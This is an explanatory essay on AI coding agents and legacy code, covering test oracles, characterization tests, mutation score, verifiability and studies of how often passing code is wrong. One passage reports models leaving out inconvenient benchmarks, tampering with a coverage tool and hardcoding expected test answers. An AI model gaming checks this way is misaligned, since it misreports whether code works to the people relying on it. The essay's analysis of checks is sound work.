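# AI coding tools on legacy systems, and why automatic checks matter for generated code

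## What makes a system legacy, and how anyone knows that code is correct

A legacy system is software that is still in use and hard to change safely, usually because it has few tests, its documentation is missing or wrong, or the people who wrote it have left. Such systems calculate payrolls, bills and pensions, often in languages that few programmers now learn. The newest tools for working on them are AI coding tools, which use large language models to write code from requests in ordinary language. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done.

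An agent in such a loop needs a way to find out whether its last edit was right. On new software this is usually a test, a small program that runs a piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A test is an automatic check because it runs without a person. Other automatic checks include comparison with another program and proofs that a machine verifies. Many old systems have few automatic checks or none. How well AI tools can handle these systems depends on what makes code hard to change and how anyone knows that it is correct, two questions that software engineers were arguing about long before the tools existed.

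### Legacy as code without tests

*Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (Feathers, 2004) argues that "legacy code is simply code without tests". In its strict sense, the term means code that a team got from somebody else, and programmers also use it as slang for tangled code that they have to change but do not understand. Feathers, a consultant, arrived at his definition after years of working with teams that had such code. Tests let a team change what a program does and quickly learn whether anything else broke. Without them, the team cannot tell whether the code is getting better or worse. Even clean code is legacy code under this definition if it has no tests, and Feathers compares making large changes to it with doing aerial gymnastics without a net.

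Code does not have to be old to be legacy, either. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, the paper that preceded the book, remarked that people were writing legacy code at that very moment, and they still are. In LeadDev's *Why AI is both the problem and the cure for legacy code* (2026), the co-founder of a digital agency describes a client who had built an app with an AI tool, found ten paying customers, and no longer wanted to touch the code for fear of breaking something.

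Not everyone accepts the definition. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher who reviewed the book on spinellis.gr, called it idiosyncratic and described legacy code by its complex structure, outdated development methods and useless documentation. Ayende objects in the title of *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*. ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) amends the definition more mildly, to code with a shortage of tests, since a system with a handful of tests is hardly safer than one with none. The critics have a point, because the word "legacy" covers two separate obstacles, and a system may have one without the other.

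### Unreadable code and untestable code

Code is unreadable when its names, structure or language hide its purpose. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers describes a short function called "formatText". It seems to strip out HTML tags, the codes in angle brackets that mark up a web page, but when it reaches a slash it jumps four characters ahead for no clear reason. Feathers could only guess at its purpose and thought the logic was probably broken. LeadDev notes that COBOL and PL/SQL, in which companies wrote many of their older business systems, tend to be less self-descriptive than modern languages.

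Code is untestable when nobody can run it in isolation, when nobody can judge its output, or both. Feathers's 2002 paper illustrates the first problem with a program for a video shop. To check how the program prices a rental, a tester has to create a "customer" object. That object depends on the object that displays customers on a screen, which in turn depends on everything a screen display needs, and the tester can spend hours setting all of this up. Global variables, which many parts of a program can read and change, also make code hard to isolate. The tester has to set every one of them to a known state before each test, or values left over from one test will alter the result of the next. Programmers can usually remove these dependencies, but only by editing the code before they have tests to catch mistakes.

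The trouble with judging output is of a different sort, and a small invented routine shows it best. An old billing program charges a late fee:

```
late_fee(balance, account_code):
    if account_code starts with "9":
        return 0.00
    return truncate_to_cent(balance * 0.015)
```

Anyone can read this code and run it by itself. It charges 1.5% of the overdue balance, drops any fraction of a cent, and exempts accounts whose account code starts with 9, which make up 1 account in 1,000. On a balance of 45.67 the exact fee is 0.68505, so truncation gives 0.68 where ordinary rounding would give 0.69. On a balance of 100.00 both give 1.50.

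The four lines of code are clear, but they do not show whether 0.68 is correct. The programmer may have truncated because a regulation or a contract forbids charging more than 1.5%, or because the language truncated by default and the programmer never thought about it. The exemption may protect staff accounts, or it may be left over from a trial that ended decades ago. An intended rule and a mistake look the same in code. Without knowing the reason for each line, a programmer may break the law by removing the truncation or preserve a mistake by keeping the exemption.

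### Oracles

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, by Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, describes a test as having two parts, an input and an oracle. Machines have long been able to generate inputs by the thousand. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the standard survey of the field. It describes nearly four decades of research on generating inputs and far less attention to how to determine the correct output.

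For some programs that question has no practical answer. Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist, called these "non-testable programs" in 1982. Her clearest example is a program written "in order to determine the answer in the first place", such as a simulation of how a new bridge will bend in a storm. The late-fee routine is different, because any clerk who knew the rule could check it with a pocket calculator. But when the rule is lost, the practical problem is the same, because nobody can say what number the program should have produced.

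An oracle can err in two ways. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them the miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and the false alarm, where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues express the same idea in logic, where G(a) is true when a behaviour *a* is right and D(a) is true when the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is right, so there are no misses. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is right, so there are no false alarms. In general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to G.

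Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim (2025), in *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs*, consider false alarms the more serious error, because they send developers hunting for bugs that do not exist, whereas a developer can always strengthen an oracle that misses bugs. That ranking suits a developer who reads the code anyway, but it suits an unattended agent much less. If nothing else checks the agent's edit before next month's bills go out, a false accept (a wrong program that passes the check) goes unnoticed until a customer complains.

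Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four broad kinds, and each does something different with the late fee.

A specification states what a program must do, independently of its code, and can be a set of logical formulas or a page of ordinary prose. A tariff sheet that reads "1.5%, fractions of a cent dropped" would confirm that the truncation is correct. However, Barr and colleagues observe that specifications, where they exist at all, go out of date quickly. If the tariff sheet dates from 1991 and does not mention accounts starting with 9, either the code's exemption for those accounts is a mistake or the sheet is out of date.

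Testers can also derive an oracle from something they already have, most often an older version of the system. Regression testing, which re-runs old tests after a change, assumes that the previous version was right about whatever the change was not meant to affect. A second program written independently can also serve as an oracle. Weyuker and a colleague proposed this for programs that could not otherwise be tested, and called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is called differential testing. If a team rewrites the late-fee routine in a modern language with ordinary rounding, for example, the two versions will disagree by one cent on exactly half of all possible balances, so the comparison exposes the difference almost immediately. It doesn't show which version is wrong, and it can't detect an error that both versions share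 because their programmers worked from the same mistaken memo.

Testers can also derive an oracle from a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between several runs of one program. For the exponential function, the results for *a* and −*a* should multiply to 1, and a tester can check that without knowing either result in advance. For the late fee, a tester might require that a larger balance on the same account never produces a smaller fee. The routine satisfies this relation with truncation and would also satisfy it with rounding, so the check cannot show which is correct. A stronger relation, that two accounts with the same balance owe the same fee, fails when one of the codes starts with 9. Somebody then has to decide whether the routine or the relation is wrong.

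Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the program's purpose. A crash is nearly always a fault, and so is writing outside the program's own memory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input and watches for crashes, therefore works on almost any program. But it can't detect a wrong result that causes no such fault, so it would accept a late fee of 0.68, 0.69 or 68.00.

When none of these is available, a person has to judge. A billing clerk with thirty years' service may know why the accounts starting with 9 pay nothing. Barr and colleagues treat human judgment as the last resort and give much of their attention to the effort it takes, since somebody has to look at every output, and random machine-generated inputs are harder for people to understand than realistic ones.

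Language models can now write the oracle or act as one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and identified the main source of authority for the verdict in each. In 35 studies it was a written description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it was the code itself or its existing tests, and in another 17 it was the model's own knowledge alone, a source that has no counterpart in the older survey. The rest relied on people, a second implementation or an earlier version. Just over half of the studies (42) used no specification to reach their verdicts.

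Their question is worth asking of any test. A test line that requires the fee on 45.67 to be 0.68 shows that the fee is correct only if the number came from the tariff sheet. The line looks the same if the number came from running the old routine or from a model's guess about how late fees usually work. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by argument, without measuring error rates, and they acknowledge that a bad specification can be less useful than a well-tried second program. They also note that agreement among several programs written by the same model is weaker evidence than agreement with an independently written program.

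### Tests that record what the code does

Most teams with a legacy system have only one oracle available, the system itself. Feathers calls a test that uses this oracle a characterization test. It records what existing code does now, right or wrong, so that later changes in behaviour show up. His method is almost mechanical. The programmer runs the code inside a test with an expectation that is bound to fail, copies the actual output from the failure message into the test as the new expectation, and repeats this for another input.

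For the late fee, the programmer might first write a test that expects an empty value for a balance of 45.67. The test fails, and the message reports 0.68. The programmer pastes in 0.68 as the expected value, and the test passes. If anyone later rewrites the routine with ordinary rounding, the test will fail, as intended.

Feathers admits that this feels like cheating, because the programmer never decides what the right answer is. He defends the practice with a story from his first years in the trade, when he fixed a bug and users complained because they had come to depend on the old behaviour. He argues that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification. In his 2002 paper, he writes that what the code did yesterday defines correct behaviour, whatever any external standard may require. That is a reasonable rule for a team that wants to tidy or translate old code without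 disturbing anyone.

But the test preserves mistakes as well as rules. Feathers's "formatText" function turns the input "<>" into nothing. He says that whether this is a bug depends on the context, and that the test should often stay until somebody has decided. In the late fee example, a characterization test on an account starting with 9 would record a fee of 0.00. If the exemption is a mistake, the test will fail when someone corrects it, and whoever is on duty may well restore the exemption.

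In 2002 Feathers wrote that he was eager to try generating such tests automatically. Language models now make this easy, but some of the tests they write pass on faulty code and fail once the fault is fixed. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. A model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault.

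Even that small share is higher than it would be in ordinary use, because test generators of this type normally repair or discard any test that fails on the current code. The researchers kept the failing tests so they could count them. After several later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. The faults were artificial and chosen because existing tests had missed them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many ordinary tests are wrong. They do show that tests can enforce a fault when the generator relies mainly on the faulty code to decide what is correct.

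### Coverage and mutation score

Teams usually judge whether they have enough tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because a test can execute a line without checking what the line did. A test that runs the late-fee routine and never checks the result raises coverage as much as one that checks the fee to the cent.

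Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. The correlation was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but low to moderate when they compared suites of the same size. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's 2021 summary for working programmers, which has the same title, more tests do find more bugs, but most of the predictive power comes from the number of tests.

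Mutation score directly measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the code one at a time, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and runs the tests against each altered copy. The score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. The faults have to be artificial because nobody usually knows the full set of real ones, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* One drawback is that every planted fault requires another run of the tests. Another is that some planted changes alter nothing that any test could observe, so a score of 100% may be out of reach. Scores on real projects can be modest. Molinelli and colleagues found that tests containing the developers' own checks scored 45% on open-source Java code.

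Programmers can do the same thing by hand. The ploeh blog post recommends it for characterization tests, because a test that has never failed may be checking nothing. The programmer writes the test, sees it pass, breaks the code on purpose, confirms that the test now fails at the expected line, and undoes the change. One test in the post made three separate checks, so its author broke the code in three different ways.

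The late fee shows how far coverage and mutation score can differ. Two tests both use a balance of 100.00. One uses an ordinary account and expects a fee of 1.50, and the other uses an account starting with 9 and expects 0.00. Together they execute every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. Four deliberate faults raise the rate to 1.6%, delete the exemption, change the 9 to an 8, and replace truncation with rounding. The tests detect the first three, for a mutation score of 75%. They miss the fourth because truncation and rounding give the same fee on 100.00. A third test, with a balance of 45.67 and an expected fee of 0.68, detects the rounding and raises the score to 100%. All three expected values came from running the old routine. If its truncation was a mistake, the third test will fail when a programmer corrects it, even though the suite scores 100% on both measures.

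## Why tasks with automatic checks suit AI better

Even a test whose expected value came from the old routine returns a result within a second, without human involvement, and can be run as often as needed. AI models benefit from such automatic checks in three ways. During training, the results show which attempts to reinforce. While an agent works, a failed check lets it fix its own mistakes. When a user has several finished attempts, checks can identify one that works. A team whose system has no checks may still benefit from the training, because the model practised on other people's code. But its agent has no check results to help it correct mistakes, and its programmers cannot quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one.

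### Checks during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an explainer from an investment firm, calls mathematics and code the perfect fit for this method, because the reward takes little compute and a lab can calculate it millions of times. When a programming exercise comes with tests, the tests can mark each attempt without a person reading it.

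In 2025 Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned this into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argued that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily a lab can train AI to do it, and he named this verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a machine can check any solution within seconds, it can check many at the same time, its verdict closely follows the solution's real quality (low noise), and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, lack the last property, but a lab can make up for it by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples.

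The late-fee routine has all five properties as long as a current tariff sheet exists. Without the sheet, there is no agreement on what counts as good output, and a faster machine doesn't fix that. Characterization tests restore the agreement by treating the old routine's output as correct, so they also preserve its mistakes.

Noisy checks also cause harm in training, because a check that passes some wrong programs rewards the model for writing them. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 attempts are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and one in five wrong ones. Then 30 correct programs and 14 wrong ones earn the reward, so nearly a third of the rewards go to wrong programs.

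Wei supports his law by pointing out that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the solved ones.

His other example is closer to legacy work. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Researchers usually worry when a system does well only on the problem it practised on, but here that was the only problem it needed to solve. Similarly, a team translating a billing system into a modern language needs only one good translation and can compare it with the old system. That comparison covers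 only the inputs the team tries, however, whereas a check on the hexagons can establish whether they fit.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached much the same view from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that the best guide in the 1980s to whether computers would take over a task was whether somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the best guide is whether a machine can verify the result, because then a model can practise. He says the practice environment must be resettable, so that each attempt can start from scratch, efficient, so that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable by an automated process. A live monthly billing run meets none of these conditions. The team cannot run March again, it gets twelve attempts a year, and it learns about errors from complaints.

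A task may be verifiable without any lab having trained a model on it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes a later talk in which Karpathy says that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Models do very well on the kinds of task that reinforcement learning covered and struggle outside them. His example is chess, where GPT-4 was far better than its predecessor, which Dubach attributes to what the lab chose to include in training. Models could improve in the same way at the languages of old business systems, since a COBOL program with good tests is as easy to check as a Python program, but only if a lab includes such exercises in training.

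### Checks while an agent works

After training, a check also helps by catching an error before the next edit builds on it. If a change to an old system takes twenty edits, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and one wrong edit spoils the whole change, the chance that the change succeeds is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

Suppose an agent runs a check after every edit and tries again whenever the check fails. The check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a right edit. If 980 of 1,000 attempted edits are right, the check stops 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 982 edits pass. Each accepted edit therefore has a 99.8% chance of being right, and the chance that 20 in a row are all right is about 96%. In general, if *s* is the chance that an attempted edit is right, *c* the share of errors that the check catches and *k* the number of accepted edits, the chance that all of them are right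 is [s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))]^k.

The check helps more on longer jobs. A change of 200 edits would succeed less than 2% of the time without it and 67% with it. An agent with the check can make ten times as many edits at the same risk of failure.

These figures rest on assumptions that favour the check. Errors are seldom independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the billing rules will make the same mistake in several places. A retry may have less than a 98% chance of success, since whatever misled the agent is still in the code. The figures also assume that errors stay in place unless the check catches them. This understates how often the agent succeeds without a check, because an agent that rereads its own work will sometimes find a mistake.

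John Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for software developers, makes a practical case in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026) for giving agents as many automatic checks as possible. He calls these checks executable oracles. He argues that nobody can rely on a model to do something well when it has the option of doing it badly, so developers should remove that option by finding a check for each aspect of the program that matters. He calls every aspect without a check a degree of freedom.

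Regehr's clearest example comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. A compiler contains small rules, called transfer functions, that work out what is certain about a result before the program runs, for instance that its last bit is always 0. A rule is sound if its conclusions are always true, and precise if they are as informative as possible. Regehr asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write some of these rules. It did reasonably well on its own. When it could use one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision, it wrote better rules than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's earlier research. He had not limited the size of the code, and the rules were rather long.

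The two tools worked because each blocked the easy way of satisfying the other. An empty rule is sound because it states nothing, and a reckless rule can be very precise, so an agent that has to satisfy both tools has little choice but to write a good rule. A single check is easier to cheat. Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, tamper with the program that measures coverage, and write the expected answers to specific tests into the code. In the late fee example, writing in the answer would mean a routine that returns 0.68 whenever the balance is 45.67, which would pass the third test but be useless for other balances.

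His account of JustHTML, a program written by a coding agent to read web pages, shows the limits of automatic checks. The agent had a large existing test suite but still produced a structure so poor that it could not go on. The human author guided it through a reorganization, and only later added automatic checks for crashes and speed. Regehr knows of no good executable oracle for structure, ease of maintenance, needless complexity or the polish of a user interface, and only partial ones for security. He concluded in March 2026 that code from the agents of that time was generally unsuitable where such qualities matter. This is a problem for legacy work because an agent that works only against tests can deliver code so tangled that nearly everyone would call it legacy, even though Feathers's definition excludes code that has tests.

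Regehr wants checks that are fast and deterministic, run on the local machine, and give output that is easy to interpret, such as the exact input on which a program fails. He found agents particularly bad with slow tools, which they either stop too early or wait for indefinitely. An agent could do little with a check that runs overnight as a batch job and ends in a printed report.

### Choosing among many attempts

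Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that an unreliable AI is acceptable as long as verifying a solution is far easier than producing it. His example is differential equations, where students may guess a solution by any method, because substituting it back into the equation shows whether it works. Wei's example is Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

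Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing a correct program for some task. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. For five attempts, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A perfect check finds a correct program whenever there is one, so the user succeeds 83% of the time. Without a check, the user has no good way to choose among the five programs, and a random pick is right only 30% of the time. Comparing the programs with one another helps only somewhat, because programs from the same model may share a mistake.

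Real checks accept some wrong programs. Suppose 30 out of 100 attempts are right, and a check accepts all of those and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 30 right programs and 14 wrong ones, so an accepted program is right 68% of the time. Extra attempts make it more likely that the user gets an accepted program, but they don't change that 68%. A user who takes the first accepted program out of five attempts gets a right one 64% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and none 6% of the time.

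If the check accepts a share *f* of wrong programs, the probability that an accepted program is right is p / (p + (1 − p)f). The table shows how this probability changes with the model's skill at the task.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Check accepts 1% of wrong programs | Check accepts 5% | Check accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 68% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

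A rough check is enough when a model is nearly always right, but it is nearly useless on tasks the model usually fails, because most of the output that passes is wrong. Old systems with unusual structures and rare languages are more likely to produce such tasks and less likely to have strict tests.

The independence assumption matters here too. A 30% success rate could mean that the model has a 30% chance on every task, or that it has a 55% chance on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. In the first case, five attempts include a right answer 83% of the time. In the second, they include one 98% of the time on the easier half and 23% of the time on the harder half, which averages to 60%. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, repeated attempts don't help. For example, if no document mentions that accounts starting with 9 are exempt from late fees and the model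 never sees the old code, all five attempts will charge those accounts late fees.

### Rare inputs

The share of wrong programs that a check accepts, treated as fixed so far, depends on the mistake. Suppose an agent rewrites the late-fee routine and leaves out the exemption, and the team compares the old and new versions on randomly chosen past billing records. Since 1 account in 1,000 is exempt, the chance that at least one of *n* records exposes the omission is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 9.5% for 100 records and 95% for 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3*k* random records for a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects 1 record in *k*.

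The same 100 records would almost certainly expose a change from truncation to rounding, since that alters half of all fees. The check is therefore excellent at catching this mistake but poor at catching the other. An agent that keeps editing until the check passes will remove the errors the check catches easily, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones it is poor at catching.

The estimate assumes that the records are a fair sample and that each exempt account owes at least 67 cents, because the fee on a smaller balance is zero. If all exempt accounts are in a file that the team did not draw from, testing more records from other files will not expose the omission. Old systems also tend to have more than one such rule. If there are ten separate exemptions, each covering 1 account in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 records has only about a 60% chance of exposing all ten omissions. The team would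 need around 5,300 records to raise that chance to 95%.

Readable code makes checking easier because a tester who has read the old code needs only one deliberately chosen record. When nobody can read the code, the tester has to try many inputs instead, as fuzzing does.

Regehr reports that Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's model wrote, passed a well-known collection of difficult test programs and other tests, but had 34 bugs that made it silently produce wrong machine code. He thinks the agent would have avoided them if it had tested its work along the way with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random test programs. Each tool can generate an enormous number of tests, so it is much more likely than a fixed collection to reach rare cases.

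### Whether the skill carries over to unchecked work

Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, points out that a problem can be verifiable in two senses. It may come with its own check, like a coding task with tests, or there may only be a set of related problems with known answers, like competition mathematics, on which a model can train. An agent that repairs an untested billing system has trained on plenty of checkable code, but has no check for the repair. Whether the training helps depends on how well the skill transfers. Karpathy thinks that unverifiable tasks have to rely on the "magic" of generalization, which may not happen, or on weaker methods such as imitating people.

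Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that two of them ran with colleagues, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power to write a paper worthy of a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

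The agents did all of the engineering without human help but, according to Kirgis and colleagues, lacked judgment. They proposed sensible directions, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and then abandoned them. They gave up their most ambitious plans within ten hours. A repeat on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agents did get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. A failing test gives an agent a specific input and a wrong output, so it has something definite to fix. When a reviewer says the evidence is unconvincing, the agent has to work out what better evidence would be, which these agents could not do.

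The study is limited because it covers only two papers, and its graders had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that a machine had written what they were grading. In the AI as Normal Technology summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a position in this debate and that some of their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck. With two papers at one date, the study can show a gap but not that it is growing.

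Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also points to a gap between coding and judgment. METR is known for measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. It reported on public models in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities still grow exponentially while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An earlier blog review of METR's work, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argued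 that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct, since real software work often lacks one.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI's benchmark results with data on its performance inside OpenAI and Google. Task lengths estimated from benchmark scores, at a success rate of 80%, were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference grew during 2026. This is the closest thing to evidence of a widening gap, but the difference reflects more than verifiability. Work inside a company also depends on context that a benchmark task supplies in full, and the benchmark figures are extrapolations.

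The main reply comes from the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), who argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In one benchmark he cites, experts and models score the same set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and related fields, and researchers compare the results. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. He also cites a threefold rise in spending on AI for law and growing sales of books written partly by AI.

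Todd expects this for two reasons. First, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on fuzzier tasks but take longer. Second, skill generalizes from tasks that are easy to verify to harder ones. He adds that the search for more efficient learning methods is probably a verifiable task itself, which could speed everything up.

He gives good evidence for his main point, that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. Some of it is less relevant to whether unchecked work is correct, since book sales and legal spending show that people buy the output. The benchmarks he cites also became measurable only after experts had graded answers or somebody had written down what counted as success. Wei describes the same process when he says people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance, such as writing test cases for a coding problem. Somebody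 would have to do that work first for an old billing system.

Both sides accept that models are weaker on open-ended tasks today, so they differ less about the present than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether the weakness will last, and a few years of trend data is not enough to settle that.

Even if a model's skill carried over completely to untested code, it would still be less reliable without a check. A model that gets 98% of its edits right on both tested and untested code would complete a twenty-edit change 67% of the time on the untested system and 96% of the time on the tested one, where it can catch and fix most of its mistakes. To reach 96% without a check, it would have to get 99.8% of its edits right the first time. If Todd is right about the pace of improvement, models may reach that level, and the advantage of checks will then shrink for changes of that length.

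### People as the check

Where no automatic check exists, a person can read the code, but Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing it. Suppose that an AI attempt takes almost no time and has a 30% chance of being right, and that a person who checks it always reaches the right verdict. On average, the person has to check 3.3 attempts to get a correct program. If one check takes a tenth of the time needed to write the program, the checks together take a third of that time. If a check takes as long as writing, they take more than three times as long, and the person would do better to write the program alone. In general, the AI saves time only if checking time, as a share of writing time, is smaller than the chance that an attempt is right. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because someone who has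 read the first attempt will read the next one faster.

People also make mistakes when they judge. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. This is weak evidence about code, because whether a paper deserves acceptance is partly a matter of taste, while a program either calculates the late fee the rule requires or doesn't. The experts in the agents' own experiment had spent months on the same questions and were confident in their verdicts. But such grading takes experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

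The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that people are poor checkers even of things they use every day. It claims that careful research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would turn up a defect that makes life worse and that the owner never noticed. It adds that manufacturers have no reason to fix these defects because buyers don't know what to look for. The claim rests on the author's own impressions, but something similar can happen with code. If a reviewer approves whatever looks right, the agent's remaining errors will be ones that look right, such as a late-fee routine that omits the exemption and looks tidier than the original.

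Some of Wei's own examples don't depend on automatic checks. He writes that a website on the scale of Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. Visitors can see some faults, and customers do report wrong bills, but people are less likely to notice a security hole or a fee that is one cent too high. People can also check by sampling. Cook describes consulting projects in which he estimates whether a model's error rate is acceptable, without expecting the model to be perfect. Sampling suits errors that are spread evenly but, like random records, it can miss rare cases. A clerk who looks at 100 random bills has at most a 9.5% chance of seeing an exempt account.

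O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* welcomes Karpathy's emphasis on verification but warns that it may prove harder than training the models, partly because a machine can only check what a person has thought of checking. Keles therefore calls verification a human endeavour and doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. For example, two testers might each write twenty tests for the late fee and agree on every expected value, but only the one who happened to include an account starting with 9 would catch the missing exemption.

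## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

The examples so far assumed that a check accepts 1%, 5% or 20% of wrong programs. Researchers have tried to measure the real figure for the tests that grade AI models. They take code that has passed and check it again with a stricter method, such as many more tests, comparison with a human programmer's solution, or expert review. They have found both misses (wrong code that passes), which inflate a model's score, and false alarms (right code that fails), which lower it.

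### Short exercises

In 2023, HumanEval was one of the most widely used benchmarks for coding models. It has 164 short Python exercises, each with a description, a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised that average to 764 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. They showed ChatGPT each reference solution and had it write about 30 demanding inputs per exercise. A program then made many small changes to these inputs according to their type, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For about half of the exercises, the researchers also specified which inputs were valid so they could discard the rest. They took the expected outputs from the reference solution, which makes the method a form of differential testing.

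"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" tested 26 models on a set of programming exercises, using both the original tests and an extended set, and nearly all the models scored lower on the extended tests. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Of the 145 GPT-4 solutions that passed the original tests, 20 failed the extended ones, so about one in seven of its passing programs was wrong.

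The same scores show what share of wrong programs the original tests accepted, the *f* in the earlier formula. By the stricter count of wrong solutions, the original tests accepted 20 of GPT-4's 39 (51%), 16 of ChatGPT's 60 (27%), and 6 of 130 (5%) from CodeGen-2B, a small and much weaker model. The tests were the same for all three models. The share probably differs because a weak model makes gross errors that almost any test catches, while more of a strong model's errors affect only unusual inputs. A team that switches to a better model therefore can't rely on the share it measured with the old one.

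The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut the extended suite to about 16 tests per exercise, GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they picked tests just to preserve branch coverage, it scored 86.0%, almost as high as on the original tests. Picking tests to detect the same planted faults lowered the score to 82.9%. Picking them to reject wrong programs written by other models lowered it to 78.7%, so this caught the most mistakes of the three methods.

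The researchers also compared the 164 reference solutions with their own and found errors in 18. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error.
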